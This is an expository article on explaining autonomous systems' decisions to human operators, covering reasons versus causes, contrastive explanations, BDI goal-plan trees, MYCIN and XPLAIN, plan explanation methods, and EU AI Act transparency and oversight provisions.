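# Explaining the decisions of autonomous systems to human operators: intent languages, ontologies and learned controllers

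## What explaining a decision to an operator requires

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions for a time without a person approving each one. Communications networks, power grids, vehicles and military robots make some use of such systems, usually under the supervision of an operator, a person who is responsible for monitoring the system and can correct or override it. Operators often need to know why the system acted as it did. Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the research field that tries to provide these explanations. It began with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned from hand-written rules and could show the chain of rules behind a conclusion. Explanation became harder once engineers started to train controllers from data, because a trained controller contains no hand-written rules to show.

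For example, a network might carry voice calls and video between two cities over a usual route and a longer southern one. One evening the controller, the program that steers the traffic, moves the video to the southern route, although no alarm has sounded. The operator asks why it moved the video there instead of leaving it on the usual route.

The operator may want the cause of the switch, meaning the physical or computational events that produced it. The queue at one router lengthened, a sensor reported the length, and the controller used that reading to calculate a higher score for the southern route. She may want the reason, meaning the goal, belief or preference on which the controller based its choice. It had a target of keeping the delay on voice calls under 30 milliseconds, and it estimated that the usual route would fill up within ten minutes. Or she may want a forecast of how long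 the video will stay on the southern route and what the controller will do if that route fills up too.

Any of these answers can be true but useless for a given task. A technician who suspects a broken sensor needs the cause. An operator deciding whether to override the controller needs the reason, so that she can compare it with what she knows. If the controller predicts a surge from a football broadcast and she knows the match is off, she can safely move the video back. Whoever plans the next hour needs the forecast.

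Explaining a decision often takes more than one answer. In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it did not stop before it hit a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind and that no alternative manoeuvre was possible. Further questions reveal that it gave priority to avoiding the vehicles around it because its image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian, who was half hidden by packages, as human. The choice was reasonable given the car's false belief about the pedestrian, so an engineer needs to know what caused that belief to know what to repair.

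### Reasons and causes

In *F.EX A Coding Scheme for Folk Explanations of Behavior*, the psychologist Bertram Malle (2000) gave researchers rules for sorting people's everyday explanations of behavior, including how to tell reasons from causes. Causes explain unintentional behavior, as when Anne yawned during the lecture because she had slept too little. Reasons explain intentional actions. The agent must have been at least dimly aware of the reason when acting, and must have regarded it as suitable grounds for the action. Reasons can be desires, beliefs or "valuings", which are likings and dislikes. To check whether an explanation gives a reason, a researcher can restate it in the form "and that was her reason for choosing to do it" and see whether the result makes sense.

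The check works fairly well on the controller. "The usual route was about to fill up, and that was its reason for choosing the southern one" makes sense, while "One of its internal weights had the value 0.37, and that was its reason" does not, even when the weight did make the difference.

Malle treated the causal history of reasons as a separate category from reasons themselves. Jarron gave in because he is good-natured, but he did not think "I am good-natured, therefore I should give in". His character explains how he came to have his reasons, but is not one of them. Much of what engineers can tell an operator about a controller is causal history of this kind. The fact that they trained it on last winter's traffic explains why it tends to choose certain routes, but does not tell her which factors it used in its decision at twenty to seven. Calling the controller "cautious" has the same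 defect, and Knobe and Malle likewise distinguish explanations by stable traits from explanations by reasons.

Malle's awareness condition is awkward to apply to machines. Operators can set aside whether a program is aware of anything and require only that the system held the goal or belief at the time and that its choice depended on it. A BDI agent meets this condition by design because it chooses its actions based on explicitly stored beliefs, desires and intentions, a scheme that derives from the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2021) describes how this makes explanation fairly simple. A log preserves the agent's past mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm selects from it the beliefs and goals behind a given action. Other methods compute the reason from a goal-plan tree, which shows how an agent's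 goals break down into alternative plans and actions.

A learned controller is harder to explain. It acquires its rule for choosing actions by training on data or by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error kind, the program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and shifts towards actions that bring more reward. In the network, the reward might fall with every millisecond of delay and every lost packet. The trained controller is a function from measurements to actions. Sado and colleagues class model-free reinforcement learning, in which the program builds no model of its surroundings, as reactive behaviour, meaning that the agent responds to its inputs one action at a time. Some designs also estimate future reward, which is a kind of forecast, but an operator cannot tell from that single number what is likely to happen on which link.

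So the computation contains many causes of the decision but possibly no reasons for it. To look for reasons, researchers compute attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output, or fit a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the controller and that people can read. Researchers widely disagree about whether such methods recover the controller's reason or only a plausible story about it.

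People seem to look for reasons in explanations of autonomous systems, even though one might argue that engineers should explain learned controllers only in terms of causes. In *People attribute purpose to autonomous vehicles when explaining their behavior* (2025), 54 people explained what a vehicle did in 14 driving scenarios and 382 people judged explanations. They rated explanations by purpose as clearly better than counterfactual ones, which describe what would have happened otherwise. How purposeful an explanation seemed was also the best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found it, and it made no difference whether a person or a computer drove the car. These ratings do not show that anybody supervised a vehicle better. They do suggest a hazard, because if people trust an explanation just because it seems purposeful, they will probably also trust a false statement of purpose.

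### Intent and intention

In network engineering, an intent is an operator's instruction to a system that states the outcome wanted but not the steps to reach it, such as "Keep voice calls between the two cities under 30 milliseconds." An intention is an outcome that the system itself is committed to bringing about, such as clearing the usual route of video before seven o'clock, and the system has to report it to the operator.

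The literature does not always distinguish communicating intent from explaining a decision. *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication* (Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2019), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes both people and software agents as communicating their "intent" in terms of mission objectives. In one example, an agent sends a ground robot to watch a bridge, and the robot falls behind schedule. The human can raise the importance of timeliness and then assess the agent's revised plan, or suggest a drone and let the agent work out the implications. This is a good account of how an operator corrects an intent. Explaining why the agent chose the ground robot in the first place is a separate task, and clearer instructions from the human would not accomplish it.

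A controller cannot explain its decisions just by repeating the operator's stated intent, even if that intent is written in a precise language. Repeating it does not help her understand why the controller chose one of two routes that both satisfy it. The controller also has to form goals that nobody gave it, because the delay target does not mention video or seven o'clock. If she has asked for both low delay and low energy use, the choice may depend on a trade-off that her instructions left open. A learned controller may also fail to follow the intent, because errors can arise when engineers turn the intent into a reward or when training turns the reward into behaviour. If such a controller gives its instructions as its reasons, the explanation is false, however precisely it is worded.

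The operator also cannot infer the intention from the action alone. *Explaining Agent Intentions* (Montese, 2026) describes a vehicle that brakes hard and stops when another car merges from the left. It could instead have slowed smoothly, or kept its speed, expecting the other car to yield. The route change is just as ambiguous, since a controller might move video traffic to relieve congestion, save power, or empty a link before maintenance.

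An ontology, a formal vocabulary of classes and relations that people and machines can share and reason over, helps with part of this. A network ontology might define "link", "flow" and "delay target", and a relation "serves" between an action and the target it is meant to achieve. An operator can then state an intent without ambiguity, and a system can report an intention in words she already uses. But the ontology only defines the relation, so the controller still needs a way to determine which target a particular action served and why the alternative would have served it less well.

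### Why this and not that

The operator asked why the video was on the southern route and not on the usual one. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed over 250 publications from the social sciences and concluded that people generally ask for explanations this way. They want to know why one event happened instead of another, which Miller calls the foil. They may not state the foil explicitly. An answer to such a question is a contrastive explanation, and its content depends on the foil. The expected queue explains why the video was on the southern route instead of the usual one. If the operator had asked why it wasn't on the satellite link, the answer might have been cost, and the queue would have been irrelevant.

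*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) adopts the philosopher Peter Lipton's "difference condition", which requires an answer to cite something that differs between the fact and the foil. Suppose a program has classified a picture as some other bird and a user asks why it is not a magpie. Pointing to the beak, feathers, wings and feet doesn't help, because magpies have those too. Likewise, telling the operator that the southern route was working and had spare capacity doesn't help if the same was true of the usual route. An attribution method can easily produce such an answer, because an input may contribute a lot to a score without distinguishing the two options.

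Miller also found that people expect an explanation to select one or two causes from many. He acknowledges a risk in this selection by calling it biased, since an explanation can be entirely true and still omit the factor that mattered most. People find statistical generalisations unsatisfying without a causal explanation, so "the controller does this in 82 per cent of similar cases" would explain little to most operators. They also treat explanation as part of a conversation, in which the speaker takes account of what the listener already believes.

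*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubts that all explanation is contrastive. He thinks that even if it were, traditional theories could handle this and the "contrastive turn" would be unnecessary. The paper still finds contrastive explanations worth pursuing, because they concern one event and are simpler to produce than a complete account of a model. The dispute probably matters little to an operator, because she has a foil in mind and an answer that ignores it misses her question. A more serious reservation is that Miller's evidence comes mostly from everyday explanation between people, a setting rather different from a busy control room.

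Writers often confuse contrastive explanations with counterfactual ones, as *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out. A counterfactual explanation gives a small change in the inputs that would have led to a different outcome. For example, if the queue had been a fifth shorter, the video would have stayed on its original route. The distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible, but it remains clear in a network with a dozen routes, because the smallest change that alters the decision may send the video down a route the operator never asked about.

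Foils also create work for the engineer. Winikoff points out that tracking which modules took part in selecting X can be enough to answer "why did you do X?" To answer "why did you not do Y?", the system must have recorded the alternatives at the time, or someone must be able to go back to the module and explore how it might have selected Y. If the controller never considered the usual route, that is the true answer to the operator's question, but a system that compares the two routes only after the question arrives will hide it.

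### What an explainable agent must be able to do

In *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017) considered a robot that receives instructions, carries out a military mission with little or no interaction, and then answers a supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They argued that such an agent needs four abilities. It must explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, why it preferred one of them, and what it expected from each. It must report the actions it carried out, in as much detail as needed, and relate them to its goals and inferences. It must explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted, and say, if asked, what would have been better in hindsight. Finally, it must give all these explanations in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people find familiar, however it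 represents the information internally.

To support these abilities, Langley and colleagues called for a representation of choices and the criteria for making them, an "episodic memory" that records the options considered and the one chosen, and a way to retrieve the relevant part of that memory when asked a question. Earlier agents for tactical air combat (1994) and small army units (2004) recorded their decisions, gave reasons on request and handled questions about what would have happened otherwise, but they reacted according to stored knowledge and did not generate their own plans. In 2017, Langley and colleagues knew of no system that met all four criteria.

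Their specification suits a planner better than the network controller. They assumed an agent that searches through possible plans and so has alternatives and reasons to record, and they noted that statistical learning had made explanation more difficult. A learned controller can log every measurement and action and still have nothing to enter under "reasons for preferring". The explanation also cannot wait for a debriefing, since the operator may have only a minute or two in which an override would help.

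Barnes and colleagues describe the situation awareness-based agent transparency (SAT) model for people who supervise agents in real time. In this model, a display shows the agent's plan, then the logic behind it, then the predicted outcomes with their likelihood. These correspond to the intention, the reason and the forecast described above. The model leaves out the cause, which seems right for an operator but not for the technician with the broken sensor.

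### What the rules demand

Standards and laws require less than this, and mostly require something else. IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard from the engineers' association IEEE, grades the transparency of autonomous systems from level 0 to level 5, separately for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, the lower levels concern documentation and training. At level 3 the user can ask for a brief and immediate explanation of what the system has just done, at level 4 she can ask for a forecast of what it would do in a hypothetical situation, and at level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to her needs. Level 3 comes closest to the operator's question, although a system might meet it by giving a cause instead of a reason.

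The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has issued guidance on machine learning in aviation as a non-binding concept paper. It separates the explanations that developers and investigators need from "operational explainability", which is for the pilot or air traffic controller using the system in service. Under its objectives for operational explainability, the applicant should identify which outputs need explaining, present the explanation clearly, choose a suitable level of detail and timing, and let the user request more. The attention to timing is welcome and largely missing from other rules.

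The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who build AI systems, and on deployers, who use them. The network company would be a deployer. *Article 13* requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose controller has no such capacity would seem to have nothing to describe.

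According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must deliver the system so that the people overseeing it can, "as appropriate and proportionate", understand its capacities and limitations, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system safely. An operator could have all these abilities without learning why the system made a decision. She might know the controller's error rates, correctly read its output as "southern route", remain wary of relying on it too much and have a stop button within reach. The article may still require explanation by implication, since an operator arguably needs some idea of the grounds for a particular decision to judge whether to override it, but the text leaves the means to the provider.

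Only Article 86 grants a right to an explanation, and it does not help the operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right belongs to a person affected by a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and it covers the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 exempts the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The law firm Steptoe explains that affected persons therefore cannot use the right against safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The exemption is limited to safety components.

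It is doubtful that the network controller counts as high-risk. *Recital 55* of the Act describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or the health and safety of persons and property. Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrows this category further. Whether a system qualifies depends on the purpose the provider declares, and systems that serve solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation do not qualify. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, on the Commission's draft guidelines, describes the category as narrow, with conditions that must all be met. On this reading, a controller that only balances load would fall outside the category, and Articles 13 and 14 would not apply. The answer might be different if the provider declared that the controller was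 there to keep emergency calls running.

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Omnibus moved the date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers regulated products, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page gives 2 August 2028. The postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and those sections include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it may not share their new date.

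### How to judge an explanation

None of these rules specifies how to judge whether an explanation is good. The first test is faithfulness, meaning how closely the explanation matches the process that produced the decision. For a BDI agent, an engineer can compare the explanation with the log. For a learned controller, the engineer has to intervene. If the explanation cites the queue on the usual route, for example, they can change the queue reading and see whether the choice changes. Winikoff raises the related problem of verifying that explanations are authentic and honest, and suggests using separate hardware or encryption to make the record tamper-proof, though this cannot show that the recorded reasons drove the choice.

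A faithful explanation may still mean nothing to the person who receives it. Langley and colleagues proposed measuring understanding by asking people to rate an explanation's clarity and suitability and, more objectively, by testing how well they can predict what the agent will do in future situations. The prediction test deserves more weight. Sado and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which the explanations that users considered good were not the same as the ones that helped them predict a system's behaviour.

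Finally, the explanation should improve what the operator does, so that she overrides the controller more often when it is wrong and less often when it is right. Even a faithful, well-understood explanation can fail here if it arrives too late, and a convincing false reason can make her decisions worse than no explanation would. Barnes and colleagues report that displays built on the SAT model reduced both kinds of error in three military settings, but each trial was a static situation that did not depend on the one before. In a live network, what the operator does about the video at twenty to seven changes the choices she and the controller have at seven.

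## Formal methods that compute reasons from explicit goals and plans

Some programs choose their actions from goals, rules or plans written by a person. A second procedure can compute the reason for an action from this material and a record of what happened. Researchers have built such explanation methods for expert systems, BDI agents and automated planners.

### What a trace of rules leaves out

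MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infectious diseases and the drugs to treat them. Its knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules, each with a number for the strength of its conclusion. To identify an organism, MYCIN looked up the rules that could conclude an identity and then tried to establish their conditions, either through further rules or by asking the doctor. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the "history tree" in which the program recorded this work. Each node held a goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for that goal, and the reason any of them had failed.

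Two commands let the doctor move around this tree: WHY moved up it and HOW moved down. In one sample consultation, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor typed WHY. The program answered that it was trying to determine the organism's category, listed what it had already established about the organism, and printed the rule that needed the missing fact. A second WHY moved up one goal, to the organism's identity. When the doctor used HOW to ask about one of the listed facts, MYCIN named the rule that had established it. For another fact, it replied that the doctor had supplied it in answer to question 11.

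MYCIN could even handle a simple foil, meaning an alternative to the conclusion it had reached. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for every rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus and found one. That rule did not apply because it required a round organism and this one was a rod.

The answers were faithful because they came from the record of the reasoning, but they could still be unhelpful. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students and found that much of what the students needed was missing. For example, one rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule did not include the reason, which is that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Without knowing this, a doctor can only obey or ignore the rule, and cannot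 judge whether an infection is dangerous enough to justify the damage.

Clancey also found questions that MYCIN could not answer with a reason. The program tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so if a rule about alcoholism came before one about steroids, it asked about alcoholism first. The true answer to "why did you ask about that first?" was a rule number, which is a cause rather than a reason. The order of the conditions inside a rule often reflected its author's diagnostic strategy, but nobody had written the strategy down, so MYCIN could not explain that order either.

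Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found that the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that set doses of a heart drug, could describe its steps but not justify them. In 1979 he had medical students and fellows use the program and ask questions aloud. One asked why it recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The program produced its explanations by translating its code, or a trace of the code, into English. If a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, the explanation was that the program was beginning therapy, that this included checking sensitivities, and that it was now checking the one due to calcium. The explanation could not include the medical reason, which is that high calcium makes a dangerous heart rhythm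 more likely. The programmer had needed that fact to write the code, but the code ran without it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder.

His remedy, XPLAIN, generated the advisor automatically and recorded how it did so. An engineer supplied a domain model, which held causal facts such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and a set of domain principles, which held general strategies. One principle was to reduce the dose if the patient shows a finding that can cause the same dangerous condition as too much of the drug. XPLAIN matched this principle against the domain model, found that high calcium and low potassium both fitted, and wrote a check for each. When a user later asked why the program needed the potassium level, XPLAIN could retrieve the principle and facts behind the check. It explained that low potassium and digitalis can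 both cause the same dangerous heart rhythm, so the program would lower the dose if potassium was low.

A network operator can meet the same problem. Suppose the controller follows a rule that moves video off any route with a forecast load above 85 per cent. A trace would show her the rule and the forecast, but not that above this load voice packets start to wait behind video packets. She therefore could not see that the rule is pointless on a link where voice has reserved capacity. XPLAIN would help her only if someone had put the fact about voice packets into the domain model. Someone still has to write down the justifications, but at an earlier stage, when it is probably easier.

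### Reading reasons off a goal-plan tree

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends Winikoff's earlier method, which could answer only "why did you do X?", with an algorithm that also answers "why did you do X instead of Y?". Both methods explain actions in terms of desires, beliefs and valuings, following Malle's evidence that people explain their own choices this way.

The algorithm works on a goal-plan tree. The leaves are actions, each with a pre-condition that must hold beforehand and a post-condition that holds afterwards. Every other node is a goal with at least one child, and a child may carry a condition that has to be true before the agent can select it. Each goal also has a type, which fixes how the agent deals with the children:

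- *all*: do every child, in any order.
- *seq*: do every child, in the given order.
- *one*: choose one child whose condition holds.
- *sone*: choose one child by going through them in order and taking the first whose condition holds.
- *xone*: choose one child, where the conditions are mutually exclusive, so that only one is ever available.

Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. The top goal has three children. The agent can get free but poor coffee from the kitchen, which requires a staff card. It can get free and decent coffee from Ann's office, if Ann is in. Or it can buy good coffee at a shop, if it has money. The kitchen option is a sequence in which the agent gets a staff card, goes to the kitchen and then gets the coffee. The first step is a choice between the agent's own card and a colleague's.

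To explain an action, the algorithm starts at that action and works upwards through the tree, using the record of what the agent did and which conditions held.

The method collects desires from the goals above the action but leaves out goals that only offer a choice, because "I wanted coffee" is less informative than "I wanted kitchen coffee".

The algorithm collects beliefs about the pre-conditions of the action and of the actions before it, except those that an earlier action brought about. An agent explaining why it got coffee at the shop need not mention that it was at the shop, since it had walked there. The algorithm also collects the conditions on the action and on the goals above it, which show why that branch was available. Finally, it considers the options the agent could not take. At a *one* node it reports every sibling whose condition failed. At a *sone* node it reports only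 the failed siblings that came earlier in the order. At an *xone* node it reports none, because the chosen child's condition already implies that the others were false.

The algorithm derives valuings only from *one* nodes. If the agent passed over an available option, the algorithm reports that the agent valued it less than the option it chose.

Now suppose that Ann is out, the agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the full answer has six factors. Only two of them remain in the answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?"

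| Factor in the full answer | Where it comes from | Kept when the foil is a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire: get kitchen coffee | Goal above the action | No, either card serves it |
| Belief: I have my own card | Condition for the action itself | Yes |
| Belief: a staff card is available | Condition on the kitchen option | No, either card needs it |
| Belief: Ann is not in her office | Failed condition of the office option | No, it bears on where to get coffee |
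| Valuing: own card over a colleague's | Available option passed over at the choice of card | Yes |
| Valuing: kitchen coffee over shop coffee | Available option passed over at the choice of coffee | No, it bears on where to get coffee |

The algorithm uses the foil to filter the explanation. It finds the lowest node above both the action and the foil, where the two courses of action diverge. In this example, that node is the goal of getting a staff card. The algorithm removes desires and conditions attached to any shared goal, because they would have held equally for the foil. It keeps facts about choices only if the choice took place at that node or below it. It also removes the pre-conditions of earlier actions. Winikoff argues that a person who asks about one action implies that it was the first surprising one, and so needs no account of the steps that led to it.

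The filter is rather coarse. If the operator asks about the same morning, "why did you get your own card instead of going to the shop?", the two courses of action split at the top of the tree, and by Winikoff's definition all six factors stay in the answer. One of them is Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop. A question that names no foil also gets all six factors. The algorithm finds every valid foil, meaning every action the agent could have started instead at some choice above the one it took, and combines the answers, and the shop is a valid foil for the card. The filter helps the operator most when she names an alternative close to what the agent did.

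The algorithm infers a valuing from the fact that an option was open and the agent did not take it, rather than looking up a stored preference. This is accurate if the agent compared the options. But an agent might run the first plan in its file whose condition holds, and then "I preferred my own card" would present the order of lines in a file as a preference, which repeats Clancey's problem with rule numbers. The *sone* type exists for this kind of ordered selection and produces no valuings, so the truth of the explanation depends on the engineer giving the node the right type. Winikoff notes that engineers can also add each option's effects on things the agent values, such as price or quality, so that the answer can include why the agent preferred one option to another.

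### How much the foil shortens the answer

An explanation with six factors is manageable, but one for a larger agent may have dozens. Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to compare the lengths of full and contrastive explanations. He modelled the settings on a published 22-node tree for a pancake-making robot. Each random tree had at least 20 nodes, a depth of up to five, and two to five children per goal. For every action in every tree, his program constructed a run in which the agent performed that action. It then counted the factors in the full explanation and in the contrastive explanation for each valid foil.

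Once the full explanation exceeded about ten factors, the median length of the contrastive explanation stayed roughly constant, so the foil removed almost all the factors that a bigger tree added. Contrastive explanations were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics application. These two trees matter more than their number suggests because Winikoff did not design them for his test.

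The test measures only the number of factors, so it cannot show that anyone understands a short answer better, and participants in Winikoff's own study did not consistently prefer the short answers. It also counts every valid foil equally, although an operator would ask about some alternatives often and others never, and it always supplies the foil explicitly. The program assigned truth values to the conditions so that the required action was chosen, without running an agent. The result is good evidence that the algorithm scales, but it does not show whether a tree describes what a working agent does.

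### Forcing the alternative into the plan

A programmer writes the alternatives into a goal-plan tree, whereas an automated planner starts without them and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It works from a model that specifies the initial situation, the goal, the available actions with their pre-conditions and effects, and often a quantity to minimise. Engineers usually write these models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL).

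The resulting plan can be hard to follow. *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments* (Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues) shows one for an underwater vehicle, with sixteen timed actions such as moving between waypoints, mapping a structure and turning a valve. The software it describes puts such plans into plain sentences as the vehicle carries them out, and reports failures and changes of plan. This helps an operator keep track of the vehicle, but it doesn't explain why the planner chose those actions, because a plan doesn't include that information in any notation.

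In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) first examined what people want to know about plans. They showed 15 participants plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". About 90 per cent of all the questions were contrastive and concerned a particular decision in the plan. Participants most often asked why the plan used an action at all (75 questions). Another 35 questions were about why it used one action instead of another at a given point, and 17 were about why it left an action out. The rest of the contrastive questions concerned order and timing. The study was small and covered questions about models that people already know well. Krarup and colleagues report that users of an automated drilling system asked mostly about the model as a whole during early development, and moved on to particular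 actions once they trusted it.

One method answers "why A and not B?" by making the planner produce a plan that does B. The software turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the model, and solves the altered problem with the same planner. The user then compares the new plan with the original.

Suppose the network controller is a planner, and its plan moves the video to the southern route at 18:40 and back at 21:00, at a cost of 40 units. The operator asks why it doesn't leave the video where it is. The software forbids the move and runs the planner again. The new plan switches on a reserve link for the evening and costs 65 units. She then asks for a plan that also keeps the reserve link off, and the planner finds none that holds voice delay under 30 milliseconds. She now knows that the move keeps voice delay within the limit without the reserve link, which saves 25 units.

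This is a good way to explore a decision, and the operator can start without a complete alternative in mind. She may even improve the plan, because a planner that does not guarantee an optimal plan can produce a better one when constrained. Krarup and colleagues expect experts to challenge plans for that reason. But each question requires another run of the planner, which matters if she has only a minute or two.

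The method also cannot answer questions about the planning process, as Krarup and colleagues acknowledge, because it adds the constraint to the model and leaves the planner unchanged. It compares the options only after the question is asked, so it does not show whether the planner ever considered the reserve link. The comparison is probably good enough for deciding whether to override, but it is not enough for investigating why the planner overlooked something.

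Krarup and colleagues also base their method on the assumption that the operator and the planner essentially agree on the available actions, their preconditions and effects, the objects involved, the starting situation and the goal, and differ only over constraints, preferences and costs. If the operator is mistaken about what an action requires, she may compare many plans without discovering her mistake.

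### Correcting the operator's picture of the task

A plan may be the best one in the planner's model but look foolish to a person whose model of the task is different. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) addresses this problem with model reconciliation, which looks for the smallest correction to the person's model that would make the plan look right.

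In one example, a Fetch robot has to carry a block from one place to another. The robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, so the robot plans to pick up the block, tuck, move, and put the block down. The person watching does not know about this requirement and expects the robot to pick up the block, move, and put it down, so the tuck seems to her like a wasted step. The explanation only has to tell her that moving requires a tucked arm. Once she adds this fact to her model, the robot's four-step plan is the shortest one that works.

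Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π in model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the lowest cost of any plan in that model. The robot's plan satisfies *C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ) in the robot's model *M*ᴿ. The plan needs explaining when *C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ) in the human's model *M*ᴴ. The algorithm starts from *M*ᴴ and searches through possible corrections, each of which changes one pre-condition, effect, cost, goal, fact about the starting situation or similar item to match the robot's model. It returns the smallest set of corrections that yields a model *M*′ with *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′), which Chakraborti and colleagues call a minimally complete explanation. The explanation is contrastive because the equality means that no rival plan has a lower cost in the corrected model.

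They compare this with two simpler procedures. One gives the person every difference between the two models, which always works but may be far too long. The other gives only the differences that involve actions in the plan. This is shorter, but it can include facts she does not need and omit the difference that makes a rival plan seem better.

The smallest correction can be a complete explanation at first and then stop working when the person learns something else that is true. Suppose the person, having learned about the robot's arm, later finds out that moving also requires a lowered torso. If she still does not know that tucking the arm lowers the torso, the robot's plan fails in her model, because no step seems to lower the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define explanations that no further correction can undo. Here it would be enough to tell her at the start that moving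 requires a tucked arm and that tucking lowers the torso.

Several corrections may also tie for the smallest. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), a survey, reports that users value some corrections more than others even when the theory treats them as equivalent. The number of corrections is a crude measure of how easily a person can take them in.

The stronger assumptions are about the person's mind. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has her model of the task, in PDDL, and that she can find the best plan as well as the planner can. They say that in practice the software would have to learn her model. A control-room operator's understanding of the task is not written in PDDL, and even with the right facts she may miss the best plan. Over a long shift, software might learn roughly what she believes from her questions and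 overrides, but any error in that estimate would lead it to try to correct beliefs she does not hold.

Model reconciliation also corrects only the person's model, to bring it closer to the planner's. This is reasonable for a fact about the robot's balance. In the case of the cancelled football match, it would correctly identify the difference but offer the false statement "the match is on tonight" as the explanation. She would at least see at once where the controller had gone wrong. Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person might reject the correction and negotiate a change to the robot's model, but their algorithm does not cover that step.

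### Where the guarantee stops

A computed reason is guaranteed to be faithful only if the system used the structure behind the explanation to make its choice. MYCIN chose by its rules, and a BDI agent chooses by its plans. An engineer could also draw a goal-plan tree that matches a learned controller's usual behaviour and run Winikoff's algorithm on it. The output would have the same form, with desires, beliefs and valuings, but the controller would have used none of them. Winikoff mentions work that ascribes beliefs and intentions to other kinds of agent from their observed behaviour. Such explanations are hypotheses, and they need tests that a BDI agent's log makes unnecessary.

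Engineers must also write the structure correctly. If they choose the wrong node type, the explanation can include preferences that the agent never had. If they leave a pre-condition out of a planning model, the operator will compare the real plan with hypothetical plans that could not work in practice. Even an accurate structure may contain false beliefs that came from outside it, as when the self-driving car failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the explanation will repeat them.

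Engineers now train many controllers from data. The usual argument that these methods still apply is that a system can combine a learned controller with explicit goals and plans. Sado and colleagues describe hybrid agents, which combine quick reactions to events with deliberate planning. In one of their examples, a robot explores reactively to create waypoints and then plans its later movements from them.

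Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, propose a stricter division. A control system handles the low-level choices, using tight loops between sensors and motors, and a rational BDI agent makes the high-level ones, such as which long-term goal to pursue. They apply this design to search-and-rescue robots, satellites and adaptive cruise control. The older approach combines decisions and continuous control in a single mathematical model, a hybrid automaton. It can be difficult to work out from such a model why the system made a decision, which was one of their reasons for separating the two.

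The division also lets engineers check the agent's reasoning in advance. Dennis and colleagues prove that the agent never chooses an option it believes to be bad. Their software works through every combination of information the agent could receive and checks its choice in each case. They state that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions given its beliefs, but not the effects of those decisions in the world. Proving that nothing bad ever happens would require a model of the whole world around the system. An explanation computed from the agent's beliefs and goals likewise covers its decisions given those beliefs, but not their effects.

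In the network, a BDI agent could decide whether to move the video, while a learned controller spread the packets over the links of the chosen route. The agent could then compute an answer to the operator's question about the southern route, and she could trust it as an account of the agent's choice. The agent could not explain why a third of the packets went through one particular router, because the learned controller made that decision.

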